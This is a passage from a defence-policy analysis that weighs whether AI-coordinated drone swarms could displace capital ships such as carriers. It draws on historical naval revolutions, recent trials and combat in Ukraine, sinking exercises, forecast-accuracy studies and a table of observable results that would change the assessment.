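**Arriving together (premise 3).** Planners can time an attack before launch, but the drones may not arrive on schedule. Suppose two groups of drones fly at 180 kilometres per hour from bases 150 and 200 kilometres from a ship. The more distant group takes 67 minutes and the nearer one 50, so the nearer one leaves 17 minutes later. If the distant group meets a headwind of 20 kilometres per hour, it arrives eight minutes late, and the ship faces two small attacks instead of one large one. If the drones shared their positions in flight, the nearer group could circle until the other caught up.

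**Dividing targets (premise 3).** Bates and Quick describe an imaginary battle of 500 drones against 500 in which one side assigns a drone to each enemy. If the other side's drones each chose an enemy at random, they would leave about 184 of the 500 unattacked, because many would choose the same enemy as another drone. Dividing targets helps less when there are few of them. Drones sent at a single carrier all have the same target, so they would gain more by dividing up roles. For example, Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, that a swarm that met air defences might send some drones to draw their fire, then send the rest through the gap.

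Drones can also divide a search. Three hours after a sighting, a carrier steaming at 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 25,000 square nautical miles. A drone flying at 100 knots and seeing five nautical miles to each side searches 1,000 square nautical miles an hour. Ignoring the ship's further movement, 25 drones that split up the circle could cover nearly all of it in an hour. The same drones searching at random would cover about 63%, because they would often search areas that others had already covered.

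**Working when the enemy jams radio links (premise 2).** A drone that recognizes and follows its own target does not need an operator's video link for the final approach, but the drones in a swarm still need links to one another. According to a Chinese article that Ditter cites, a swarm's function is "limited or even useless" when the enemy blocks communication. Short-range radio is harder to jam from far away than a link to a distant headquarters, but its signals can still reveal the swarm, just as radio messages revealed the wolf packs in 1943.

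**Recognizing ships (premise 2).** Software has to tell a carrier from a tanker, and a real ship from a decoy. Scharre suggests that drones could vote on what they see. If each of five drones is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But drones that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If any decoy that fools one drone fools them all, voting leaves accuracy at 80%, and the whole swarm attacks the decoy one time in five. Wu warns that an enemy might also work out the swarm's algorithms.

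**Needing fewer operators (premise 3).** If every drone needs a trained pilot, a country will run short of pilots before drones. In January 2025, Sweden unveiled a programme intended to let soldiers control 100 drones at once. Chinese state television has claimed that one person can control more than 200, according to 3DTested's *China reveals 200 strong drone swarm*. People would still have to fuel, arm, launch and repair the drones.

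### What software leaves unchanged

Better software does not increase a drone boat's range or speed. The US Navy's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot sea drone, can carry up to 1,000 pounds and travel 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, according to Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel* (2026). Operators can control these boats one at a time or as a swarm. At 22 knots, they are slower than a carrier moving at 30 knots, just as submarines in 1914 were slower than their targets. By the same geometry, they can intercept the carrier only if they start within about 47° on either side of its course. Spreading many boats across a wide area makes an interception more likely, but leaves most of them too far away to join the attack.

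Software can extend endurance a little. Wu cites algorithms from the US Naval Research Laboratory that help long-endurance aircraft manoeuvre to stay airborne longer. But a drone built to fly 50 kilometres still could not cross the Philippine Sea.

A larger vehicle could carry small drones most of the way. In 2024 China showed the Jiu Tian, an 11-ton uncrewed aircraft that, by several accounts, can carry up to 100 smaller drones more than 4,000 miles. If half its weight were drones, each would weigh about 50 kilograms, including its engine, fuel and warhead. Shooting down the Jiu Tian before it released them would destroy the whole swarm. The *Shandong*, one of China's aircraft carriers, might also carry a swarm. *Survey of PRC Drone Swarm Inventions*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, mentions that the Chinese press reported in 2022 on drones that could launch from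 the ship.

AI may strengthen the case that a cheap weapon can disable a capital ship. A drone that can pick out a radar or an aircraft on deck may do more harm than one that hits the nearest piece of hull, so better aim reduces the number of hits needed to put a ship out of action. But the warheads are still small, and better aim would not let a light drone break the hull of a 100,000-ton ship.

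### The evidence so far

The table ranks the public evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light show | Guangzhou, 2018 | Drones flew in patterns | An enemy and a military task |
| Laboratory or company test | Zhejiang University, 2022; Shield AI, 2026 | Drones avoided trees while following a target; aircraft reassigned targets in flight | Anyone shooting back |
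| Scripted exercise or demonstration | Chinese landing exercise, 2021; *Simpson*, 2025; Auterion, 2026 | Drones scouted a defended shore, hit an empty ship and hit a tank | A defender free to respond |
| Combat use by small groups | Ukraine, groups of three to eight | Software coordinated attacks on Russian positions | Large numbers, and warships as targets |
| Combat use of a true swarm | None established | | |

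Shield AI, an American company, announced the most relevant of the tests in June 2026. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, the company's software flew two different types of aircraft together in Oklahoma. A V-BAT, which can fly for hours, relayed messages to faster attack drones when jamming blocked their direct link to the ground. The software changed their routes and redistributed their targets without human help. The test was close to a swarm in the strict sense, but the group was small and the only evidence is Shield AI's own account. If the attack drones depended on one V-BAT, that aircraft would be the kind of single point of failure that Bates and Quick warn about.

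A demonstration in Maryland that August left more to the operator. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells a reporter's visit to a farm where the company Auterion flew five small drones at an old British tank. The operator chose five points on a picture of the tank and pressed a button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres on their own and struck one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosive. A person had already done two of the harder parts of the job, finding the target and dividing it up. In September a Swedish drone chose its own target and bombed it, but it flew alone and relied on a map that a human had drawn, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

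In 2020 a Chinese state-owned electronics company tested a truck that could launch 48 small fixed-wing drones, and a year later it tested a launcher for 200. A Chinese air force professor called the second test an important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that China did not yet have one. Launching 200 drones does not show how well they would cooperate after losing half their number, and no public test has settled that question.

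The best evidence comes from Ukraine. The Cipher Brief, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to coordinate groups of three to eight drones. By September 2026, Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems, said that Swarmer's software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The two figures probably count different things, since software can support a mission without coordinating a group. In the system Fink and Westlake describe, the software suggests which drone is best placed to continue, and a human operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack.

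Whether these groups count as swarms depends on the definition. Some experts accept three drones that coordinate by themselves. Bates and Quick require a system that has no leader or central controller and keeps working as its members fail, so they had found no true swarm. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at CNA, similarly told The Cipher Brief that the parts existed but none of it had "really come together yet". He thought the hardest problem was adapting when the target or the battlefield changed.

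For capital ships, the size of a drone group and what it has attacked matter more than whether it is called a swarm. Eight well-coordinated drones are unlikely to overwhelm the defenses of a destroyer that is ready for them. Unlike soldiers in trenches, a destroyer can also move at 30 knots and carry long-range interceptors. Ukraine's boat attacks on Russian ships are better evidence of how ships can be attacked, but people steered those boats remotely, so the attacks don't show what AI coordination can do.

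### The sinking of the *Simpson*

In September 2025 the US Navy used drones against a retired frigate, the *Simpson*, in the Atlantic. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) called the ship the first American warship "sunk by an autonomous swarm" and said the era of "drone-enabled sea control" had arrived.

Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026), the article on which Small Wars Journal relied, describes something much smaller. The warship *Cooperstown* launched four aerial drones and one sea drone, which together made three strikes as part of a larger live-fire attack that sank the retired warship. People on shore did most of the coordinating. Small Wars Journal also says that a data centre aboard the *Cooperstown* processed images of many kinds of ship, but Defense One reports that delays, including a hurricane, kept the data centre from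 processing much of the exercise data.

The Dignified Rant (2026), a sceptical blog, points out that the *Simpson* was old and stationary, with no crew to defend her or control damage. Mitchell's critics said the same about the *Ostfriesland*, and they were right about the test but wrong about what aircraft would later do. However, Mitchell's bombers sank the *Ostfriesland* without help from other weapons, so the 1921 test at least proved that bombs could sink a battleship. The attack on the *Simpson* does not prove that drones can sink a warship.

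The exercise was more useful as practice. One of the aerial drones photographed more than 20 naval vessels sailing close together, a rare chance to collect pictures for training recognition software. The Navy had to pause most drone flights for a few days because of suspected radio interference, and bad weather and nearby crewed aircraft cut other flights short. A fleet would have to solve these ordinary problems before it could rely on hundreds of drones.

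In July 2026 the Navy tried again off Hawaii with the *Peleliu*, a retired amphibious assault ship. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (2026) describes two sea drones passing holes that missiles had already made in the ship's side and exploding at the waterline. The Navy piloted both drones, so they resembled Ukraine's boats more than an AI swarm, and other weapons had again caused some of the damage.

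### AI on the defending side

Defenders can use AI to pick small drones out of radar clutter, decide which to shoot first and steer cheap interceptors. In *Counter-Swarm*, Scharre (2015) warned that other countries would build swarms too, and he had already proposed that swarms of defending drones could destroy attacking ones.

The salvo equation shows why AI's effect on both attack and defense matters. Suppose 40 drones attack four ships, and 70% of them, or 28, would hit if not stopped. If each ship can stop seven, none gets through. If AI raises the share that would hit to 90%, or 36 drones, but also improves fire control so that each ship can stop nine, still none gets through. If only the attackers had improved, eight would have.

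Some new defences can stop many drones at once. In August 2025 Leonidas, a high-power microwave weapon, brought down 49 small drones simultaneously in a test in Indiana. This is encouraging for ships because coordination does not protect a drone whose circuits have burned out. But Pettyjohn notes that such weapons have a very short range, need a lot of energy and might damage friendly electronics. She wants other defences farther out to thin the swarm first, and thinks the United States has too few of these. In June 2025, for example, it diverted anti-drone rockets intended for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East (CNAS 2025).

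Chinese plans also call for layered defences. One article proposes attacking the launchers while the swarm is more than 200 kilometres away, jamming the swarm and firing missiles at it between 200 and 50 kilometres, and using lasers, microwaves and guns closer in, with smoke and false targets as a last resort. A fleet in the open ocean would have room for all these layers, but one in a narrow strait might have room for only the last two.

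Bendett imagines China sending 10,000 medium-range drones at a carrier group east of Taiwan and asks whether the United States has enough to stop them. One carrier group almost certainly does not have 10,000 interceptors. But the drones would have to survive attacks on their bases, fly past or around Taiwan and find the ships, and many would have to stay coordinated on the way. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) concluded that drones would matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, but that they had so far changed warfare gradually rather than revolutionizing it.

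AI may have its greatest effect on finding ships, and it is unclear whether this will favour the attacker or the fleet. In a 2025 study, RAND, an American research organization, examined whether AI helps hiding or finding more. AI can search satellite pictures, radar returns and radio signals much faster than people can. It can also help a fleet produce convincing false signals and send out decoys that behave like ships. A large ship is hard to hide, but an attacker may have to choose among twenty objects that all look like a carrier.

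### Progress in AI and effects in war

War on the Rocks' *The Calm Before the Swarm* (2024) argued that uncrewed systems were not about to transform war at sea and that long-range anti-ship missiles were still the dominant weapon. Missiles had already done more damage than drones to Russia's larger ships and did so again at Novorossiysk in September 2026, which supports the second claim. The claim about uncrewed systems is riskier because it is partly a forecast about AI, and such forecasts have tended to be too cautious.

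Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that AI experts underestimated progress, and that skilled general forecasters and the public underestimated it by more. Only the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

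This record weakens the case for dismissing swarms on the grounds that the software does not work yet. Bates and Quick's statement that true swarms did not exist was more than a year old by late 2026, and they thought the technology was within reach. They did not think smarter drones alone would be enough, but AI that writes good software may help engineers build the rest sooner.

However, AI improves some steps of the kill chain more than others, so progress in AI does not produce an equal gain in war. An attack whose five steps each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only about 33% of the time overall. If AI made identifying and aiming at the target perfect but left finding, tracking and striking unchanged, the overall rate would rise to 51%, a large gain but much smaller than the improvement in the software.

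Software also spreads faster than equipment. A company can send a new model to thousands of drones in a day, while a navy needs years to build boats, launchers and bases and train people to use them. Rapid progress in one component has misled naval forecasters before. The torpedo improved greatly, but the small torpedo boat could not keep up with a fleet in bad weather. AI therefore seems likely to coordinate fifty small boats soon, but there is more reason to doubt that those boats could catch a carrier in the open Pacific.

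## Evidence that separates a military revolution from an overconfident forecast

By late 2026 software could coordinate small groups of drones over land, but nobody had sent a large group of them against a defended warship. Torpedo boats in 1886 and bombers in 1921 had likewise impressed in trials but were unproven in battle. Aircraft went on to displace the battleship, while torpedo boats did not. Several writers have tried to explain what distinguishes such cases, though they disagree about what a military revolution is.

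### What counts as a revolution

In *Cavalry to Computer*, the American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich (1994) describes a military revolution as a combination of new technology, new ways of fighting and new organisations that makes armed forces far more effective, often by a factor of ten or more. He counts as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century. The change may take decades, but he considers it revolutionary because people realise within a fairly short period that the old measures of strength no longer work.

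Richard Hundley's 1999 RAND study, *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, defines a military revolution as a change that makes a core ability of a dominant military obsolete or irrelevant, creates a new core ability in a new kind of warfare, or does both. Carrier warfare qualifies because it made the battleship fleets' accurate gunnery obsolete.

Submarines also qualify as a revolution because they created undersea warfare, and Krepinevich counts them as one. Yet Percy Scott was wrong to predict that they would drive battleships from the sea. Drones could likewise revolutionise war without making carriers obsolete. A forecast that capital ships will become obsolete is correct only if the narrower kind of revolution occurs, in which a leading navy's main strength becomes ineffective or irrelevant.

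Hundley and Krepinevich also disagree about the role of war in proving a military revolution. Hundley finds that people often doubt a new weapon's value until it succeeds in battle, and that about as many revolutions fail as succeed. His examples of failure include the nuclear-powered aircraft and, as of 1999, the laser weapon. Krepinevich thinks a war is not essential, since navies went from wood and sail to steel and turbines without one. A peacetime trial can show that a steel ship is faster or tougher than a wooden one, but it is much harder to learn in peacetime whether a swarm can beat a fleet, because that depends on how the fleet responds.

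Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks people announce military revolutions too readily. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), he points out that Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half, which many took as a sign that the tank was obsolete. Few people drew that conclusion when Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, or when Germany's losses in 1944 reached 122% of the tanks it had owned at the start of the year.

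This is a good argument against treating losses as proof of obsolescence, but it applies less well to carriers because a carrier, unlike a tank, couldn't be replaced in months.

Biddle's other main measure, the lethality of artillery, is now outdated. He estimated that Ukrainian artillery, often aimed with the help of drones, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this as the continuation of a long, steady trend. By March 2026, however, drones caused nearly all Russian casualties in Hammes's figures. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who had doubted earlier claims of revolution, now says that the war has "revolutionized the close fight", according to Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*. His claim concerns a static front on land, where soldiers within a few miles of each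 other can hardly move unseen.

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested three common claims about drones, namely that they evade air defences, let weak countries match strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. Using the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, they argue that air defences and jamming can stop drones, that drones need expensive support and skilled people, and that troops can still hide. They see drones as one more step in air warfare's continuing contest between hiding and finding. But they studied drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and return after a mission, so their results provide little evidence about small attack drones or explosive boats, which operators expect to lose.

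The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarizes Michael Horowitz's theory that a state adopting a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy the technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training or operations. Cheap attack drones require relatively little of either, so they spread quickly. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, expect them to become a regular part of war, "just like machine guns or tanks". Armies adopted both weapons and kept their infantry. A swarm able to defeat a fleet in mid-ocean would also need satellites, launch ships and trained crews, so by Horowitz's theory fewer countries could adopt it.

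### Five tests

The writers above define revolutions in war generally. Five narrower tests can help to judge whether a weapon is displacing the capital ship:

1. It repeatedly succeeds against alert, well-defended ships.
2. It still succeeds after the defender has first adapted to it.
3. The whole system gives better value than the ship at the distance that matters.
4. Something else can do the ship's job.
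5. Well-informed navies change what they build.

Evidence of a military revolution is stronger when the targets were alert, because surprise and negligence can make almost any weapon look decisive. Schulte's count of missile attacks showed that the results depended heavily on whether the ship defended itself. Repeated successes are also stronger evidence, because a single one, like Rizzo's sinking of the *Szent István* in 1918, may be luck.

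A weapon usually works best before opponents adapt to it. The Styx missile sank the *Eilat* but never hit an Israeli missile boat in 1973. Biddle notes that in Ukraine, satellite-guided American rockets became much less accurate once Russia began jamming the signals. The test covers only the first adaptation because both sides keep adapting, and no weapon would pass a test of permanent success. If the defender adapts by leaving the area, as the Russian fleet did, the attacker has still achieved sea denial.

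The cost test has to include whatever finds the target and carries the weapon to it. Torpedo boats, for example, were cheap but unfit for the open sea. But a revolution does not have to be cheap. Krepinevich reports that by 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on older kinds of equipment. A carrier and its escorts cost more than a battleship, but no amount of spending on guns could have matched the reach of the carrier's aircraft.

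The list includes the replacement test because navies have kept vulnerable battleships and carriers when they had no better way to do those ships' work.

Navies' building plans reflect secret evidence that outsiders lack, but one country's plans prove little. Aube and Khrushchev each based their navy's plans on a forecast that capital ships would become obsolete, and their successors reversed those plans. A lasting change by several rival navies would be much stronger evidence.

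The table applies the tests using only what people could have known at the time. The 1914 column refers to June, when Scott wrote his letter, and the 1967 column refers to the weeks after the loss of the *Eilat*.

| Test | 1886: torpedo boats | 1914: submarines | 1921: bombers | 1939: carrier aircraft | 1967: missiles | December 2026: drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, defended ships | No; nobody fired at the boats in trials | No; exercises only | No; ship empty and at anchor | No; mainly exercises | No; crew never fired at the missiles | Partly; small Russian warships |
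| After first adaptation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly; sinkings continued after Russia added defences |
| Value at the distance that matters | Near ports only | Near coasts only | Unknown; Mitchell left out airfields | Partly; much greater reach than guns | Near coasts only | Near coasts only |
| Does the ship's job | No | No | No | Partly; scouting and raids | For coastal navies only | For coastal navies only |
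| Navies change what they build | France only | No | No; a few early carriers | Partly; carriers and battleships together | No; Soviet navy returning to big ships | Partly; Britain is changing, but the US and China still build carriers |

The evidence for drones today is about as strong as the evidence for carrier aircraft was in 1939, so the failure of earlier forecasts is not enough reason to dismiss this one. Drones have sunk more ships in combat than carrier aircraft had by 1939, but they have done it near land. Carrier aircraft, though still unproven in a major war, could already reach far across the ocean and do some of the battleship's work.

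Cheap drones have stayed effective longest against targets that cannot move. Horowitz and Kahn say defenders can often shoot down up to 80% of a barrage of Shaheds, yet Russia keeps sending them because the rest do enough damage. Russia said in 2026 that it aimed to build up to 1,000 of its version of the Shahed a day. Lockheed Martin made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025.

The war with Iran shows that such weapons have taken over little of the carrier's job. According to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days and damaged or destroyed at least eight American aircraft. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes over the same period. According to the Hoover Institution essay on sustained bombing, American airpower greatly reduced Iran's arsenal. Iran still kept control of the strait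 by denying access to it, but American forces carried out the kind of strikes for which navies build carriers.

### How late the tests would have recognised the carrier

American exercises had given some warning. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) describes how the *Saratoga* launched a surprise attack on the Panama Canal in 1929 and the *Lexington* made a mock attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932. The official reports focused on operational shortcomings. In 1939 even Admiral Ernest King, one of the officers most open to aviation, warned against using carriers for sustained attacks.

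Japanese land-based aircraft sank two alert capital ships off Malaya in December 1941, and carrier aircraft passed the same test at Midway in June 1942. Hundley says many American admirals had seriously doubted the carrier's power until then. Carriers took longer to meet the other tests. Jones dates the mature carrier force, with standard formations and well-directed fighters, to early 1944. That October, carrier aircraft sank the huge Japanese battleship *Musashi* despite its many anti-aircraft guns. Someone applying all five tests strictly would therefore have accepted the carrier sometime between mid-1942 and late 1944.

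That would have been too late to build the fleet that won the war. The United States ordered the carrier *Essex* in 1940 and received her at the end of 1942. If it had waited for Midway before ordering her, she would have arrived around the end of 1944 at the same pace. The Navy avoided this problem by buying carriers before they had proved themselves, along with battleships. The five tests are therefore a sensible standard for giving up an old type of ship, but much too strict for starting to buy and practise with a new weapon.

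### False alarms, hindsight and the choice of cases

False alarms continued after the missile. In the late 1980s the British historian John Keegan argued that the future belonged to the submarine instead of the carrier, according to Defense Priorities, but navies were still building carriers more than three decades later. *Nothing New*, in The National Interest, quotes the defence writer Christian Brose's claim that small numbers of large, expensive systems "will not survive on future battlefields" against swarms of intelligent machines, and criticises it as an argument people have repackaged since the 1991 Gulf War. The criticism is fair, but a repeated claim can still be true. A bigger problem is that "future battlefields" has no date, so nobody can ever show that Brose was wrong.

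Krepinevich's own forecast was hard to check for a similar reason. He wrote in 1994 that a new era of warfare might arrive within ten or fifteen years or might take several decades. A decade later, *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, in Issues in Science and Technology, still described the revolution as incomplete.

Some reassurances were also wrong, such as Lord Charles Beresford's about submarines and the US Navy General Board's about battleships. A list of only failed predictions of revolution would omit these and make scepticism look more reliable than it was.

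Hindsight also makes some trials look more important than others. The *Saratoga*'s attack in 1929 now looks like a preview of Pearl Harbor, while the French torpedo trials of 1886 look like a stunt. Both were tests without real fighting, and an observer at the time might have been equally impressed by both.

There are too few completed forecasts to provide a useful base rate. Of the four, about torpedo boats, submarines, aircraft and missiles, one came true. Even if these were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of such forecasts that come true would run from less than 1% to about 81%. They aren't a random sample, since historians remember the most famous forecasts, and each new weapon appeared in a world that the earlier ones had changed.

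The choice of cases affects studies of drones as well. *The Drone Revolution?* argues that most research on how well drones work in military campaigns covers American interventions, which are too unusual to support general lessons. Calcara and colleagues chose wars that supporters of drones had cited, which makes their study a fair test of those supporters' claims but not of every kind of drone. The five tests here have a similar weakness, since they come from the history of the battleship and the carrier and would be expected to fit it.

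Krepinevich's history includes one case from outside that period. Between about 1494 and 1650, sailing ships with heavy guns displaced the oared galley, which had to stay light and so could not carry such guns. Like the carrier, the sailing ship could do the work of the warship it replaced, and it was not a small, cheap vessel. This case adds a little support for the replacement test.

All these cases might still mislead if war at sea has changed in some basic way. *Plus ça change* (Shurkin, 2023) reviews a book by two French naval officers of the "historical school", which looks for principles that survive changes in technology. The rival "material school" holds that new weapons change war at sea so much that old battles teach little. Shurkin is sympathetic to the officers but thinks they neglect satellites. If both sides can always see each other's ships, lessons from centuries when fleets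 struggled to find each other may no longer apply.

### What a record without hits proves

American warships came through the fighting with the Houthis and Iran without an acknowledged hit. President Trump's claim that Iran fired 101 missiles at the *Abraham Lincoln* is uncertain, but it illustrates how much such a record can prove.

Suppose every missile has the same chance of hitting, *p*, and that no shot affects another. The chance that all 101 miss is (1 − *p*)¹⁰¹. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.9%, so at 95% confidence the true hit rate could be as high as nearly 3%. Dividing three by the number of shots gives almost the same answer.

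| True chance of a hit per shot | Chance of no hits in 101 shots | Chance of at least one hit in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 39% |
| 1% | 36% | 63% |
| 3% | 5% | 95% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 99% |

The upper limit for the hit rate is 3%, and the most likely rate is lower. At 3%, another 100 shots would very probably include at least one hit. Someone who initially considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would now put the chance of at least one hit in the next 100 shots at about 50%.

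Even a very low hit rate could be worthwhile for an attacker. If 3% of missiles hit, an attacker would need about 33 on average to score one hit. At $11 million each, the highest estimate Hendrix found for China's DF-21D, those missiles would cost about $370 million, less than 2% of the price of an American carrier with its aircraft. One hit might do only minor damage, but it could also put the carrier out of action for months.

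But shots in war are not independent. Missiles fired together usually rely on the same estimate of the ship's position, so if that estimate is wrong, they all miss. Suppose Iran fired the 101 missiles in five salvos, each aimed using one estimate. The record would then be closer to five trials than to 101, and five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% per salvo.

The chance of a hit also depends on how many weapons arrive at once. Both sides learn between attacks, and the defenders use up interceptors. Captains move away when the danger rises, as the captain of the *Lincoln* reportedly did, so the ship's record may partly reflect caution.

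Not all of these problems make the carrier look safer than it is. If Iran could not find the ship, the true hit rate was close to zero and would stay there until Iran got better sensors. But we could not assume the same of China, which has much better sensors.

### How accurate military forecasts have been

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements from the 1990s about what military technology would exist by 2020. The sources included a magazine article, an Army project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored each statement from 0 for false to 1 for true, and the average was 0.76.

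Forecasts about sensing, computing, communications and electronic warfare had an average accuracy score of 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar result from Albright, who found that about 80% of 1967 forecasts about computers and communications in 2000 came true, compared with less than half in other fields. These results suggest that predictions that AI will coordinate drones deserve more confidence than predictions that small boats will cross oceans.

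The high scores are weak evidence about military revolutions, though. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if someone had demonstrated, sold or fielded the technology, even if it had no effect on any war. Aube's supporters would have scored well by that standard, because the torpedo worked. Kott and Perconti also left out purely naval and air technologies, removed the forecasters' caveats, and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted.

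Forecasts do much worse under stricter scoring. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Fye and colleagues that counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date. Only 14% of forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead met this standard. Timing matters to a navy choosing ships because being "right, too early", as Dahl put it, can waste a generation of shipbuilding.

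In 2000, O'Hanlon predicted how fast 29 kinds of military technology would advance by 2020, rating each as moderate, high or revolutionary. When he reviewed these forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), he kept 19 of the ratings and changed ten. All eight of his "high" forecasts were wrong, as seven technologies advanced less than he expected and robotics advanced more. He kept his "moderate" rating for ships.

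A forecaster who had rated everything "moderate" would have matched 24 of O'Hanlon's 29 revised ratings, five more than O'Hanlon's own forecasts did. But that forecaster would have missed computer hardware, software and robotics, the three technologies O'Hanlon ended up calling revolutionary. Someone who always predicts that the capital ship will survive would likewise be right about torpedo boats, submarines and missiles but wrong about aircraft, and that one mistake could lose a war despite the good overall record.

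O'Hanlon thinks he missed the advance in robotics because he examined technologies one at a time and underestimated what people could do by combining them. A swarm combines cheap airframes, sensors, radios and AI, so it is the kind of weapon he would have underrated. Benjamin Todd found that recent AI forecasts have also been too conservative.

### Changing too early and too late

France changed its navy too early, and its torpedo boats could not help it at Fashoda in 1898. The United States made a similar but smaller mistake a century later. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* describes how "network-centric warfare", the idea that shared information would give American forces supremacy, shaped the Littoral Combat Ship, the DDG-1000 destroyer and the Army's Future Combat System. The Navy built three of the 32 destroyers it had once planned, and the Army cancelled its programme in 2009.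 Better information helped American forces defeat Iraq's army in 2003 but helped much less against the insurgents who followed.

Changing too late can be worse than changing too early. Hundley notes that in 1940 France had more and better tanks than Germany but spread them among its infantry divisions, while Germany concentrated its own. France lost the campaign in six weeks. A navy that adapts too late might lose ships it cannot replace during the war.

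If changing too late would do four times as much harm as changing too early, it makes sense to change once the forecast has more than a 20% chance of being right. But a navy can change gradually, and some choices are easier to reverse than others. Horowitz and Kahn report that the United States took only 18 months to develop and buy its copy of the Shahed. Replacing a scrapped carrier would take about nine years, so there is a strong reason to buy drones before giving up carriers.

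Buying drones quickly does not mean a navy will know how to use them. The US Navy had practised with large carriers for more than a decade before 1941, but Jones shows that it still had to work out much of its method during the war. Horowitz and Kahn say the United States spends less than 0.5% of its defence budget on cheap, accurate weapons, so it could spend several times that amount on practice without giving up its large ships.

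### Results that should change minds about AI swarms

A useful forecast includes both an outcome and a date by which it should happen. The dates below are judgements, with more time allowed for ships and equipment than for software. "Swarm" here has its strict sense.

| By the end of | Observable result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Outside observers confirm that 50 or more drones can keep coordinating under jamming after losing a third of their number | Slightly favours swarms |
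| 2028 | In most of several trials, a swarm disables a moving target ship protected by working defences | Favours swarms |
| 2028 | Ships' defences stop nearly all of several 100-drone attacks, at no more than the drones' own cost | Favours large ships |
| 2029 | Swarms still succeed after the defenders have had a year to respond | Strongly favours swarms |
| 2030 | A swarm finds and reaches a moving ship 500 nautical miles from land, with the cost of launching and guiding it made public | Strongly favours swarms if the whole system is cheap |
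| 2030 | Large warships do their job for months within reach of an enemy that uses large swarms, without serious damage | Strongly favours large ships |
| 2032 | The United States or China cancels planned carriers and pays for something else to do their work | Strongly favours replacement |
| 2035 | China has about nine carriers, as the Pentagon expects | Slightly favours large ships |

The forecast should lose credibility if navies seriously try to produce the results that favour swarms and keep failing. The passing of a predicted date means little if nobody has tried, or if a long peace has left the hardest questions about both drones and carriers unanswered.

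Both sides already expect results such as bigger drone light shows, better scores on AI tests and the sinking of more empty ships at anchor, so these should change few minds. Trials that navies announce in advance are more informative than successes that companies reveal afterwards, because a company can keep quiet about its failures.

A battle would be better evidence than any trial, but people could still misread it. If ten remotely piloted boats sank an alert destroyer, that would be strong evidence that cheap weapons can sink warships, but almost no evidence that AI coordination works. Investigators would need to find out who or what chose the targets, how many drones set out and how many failed on the way.
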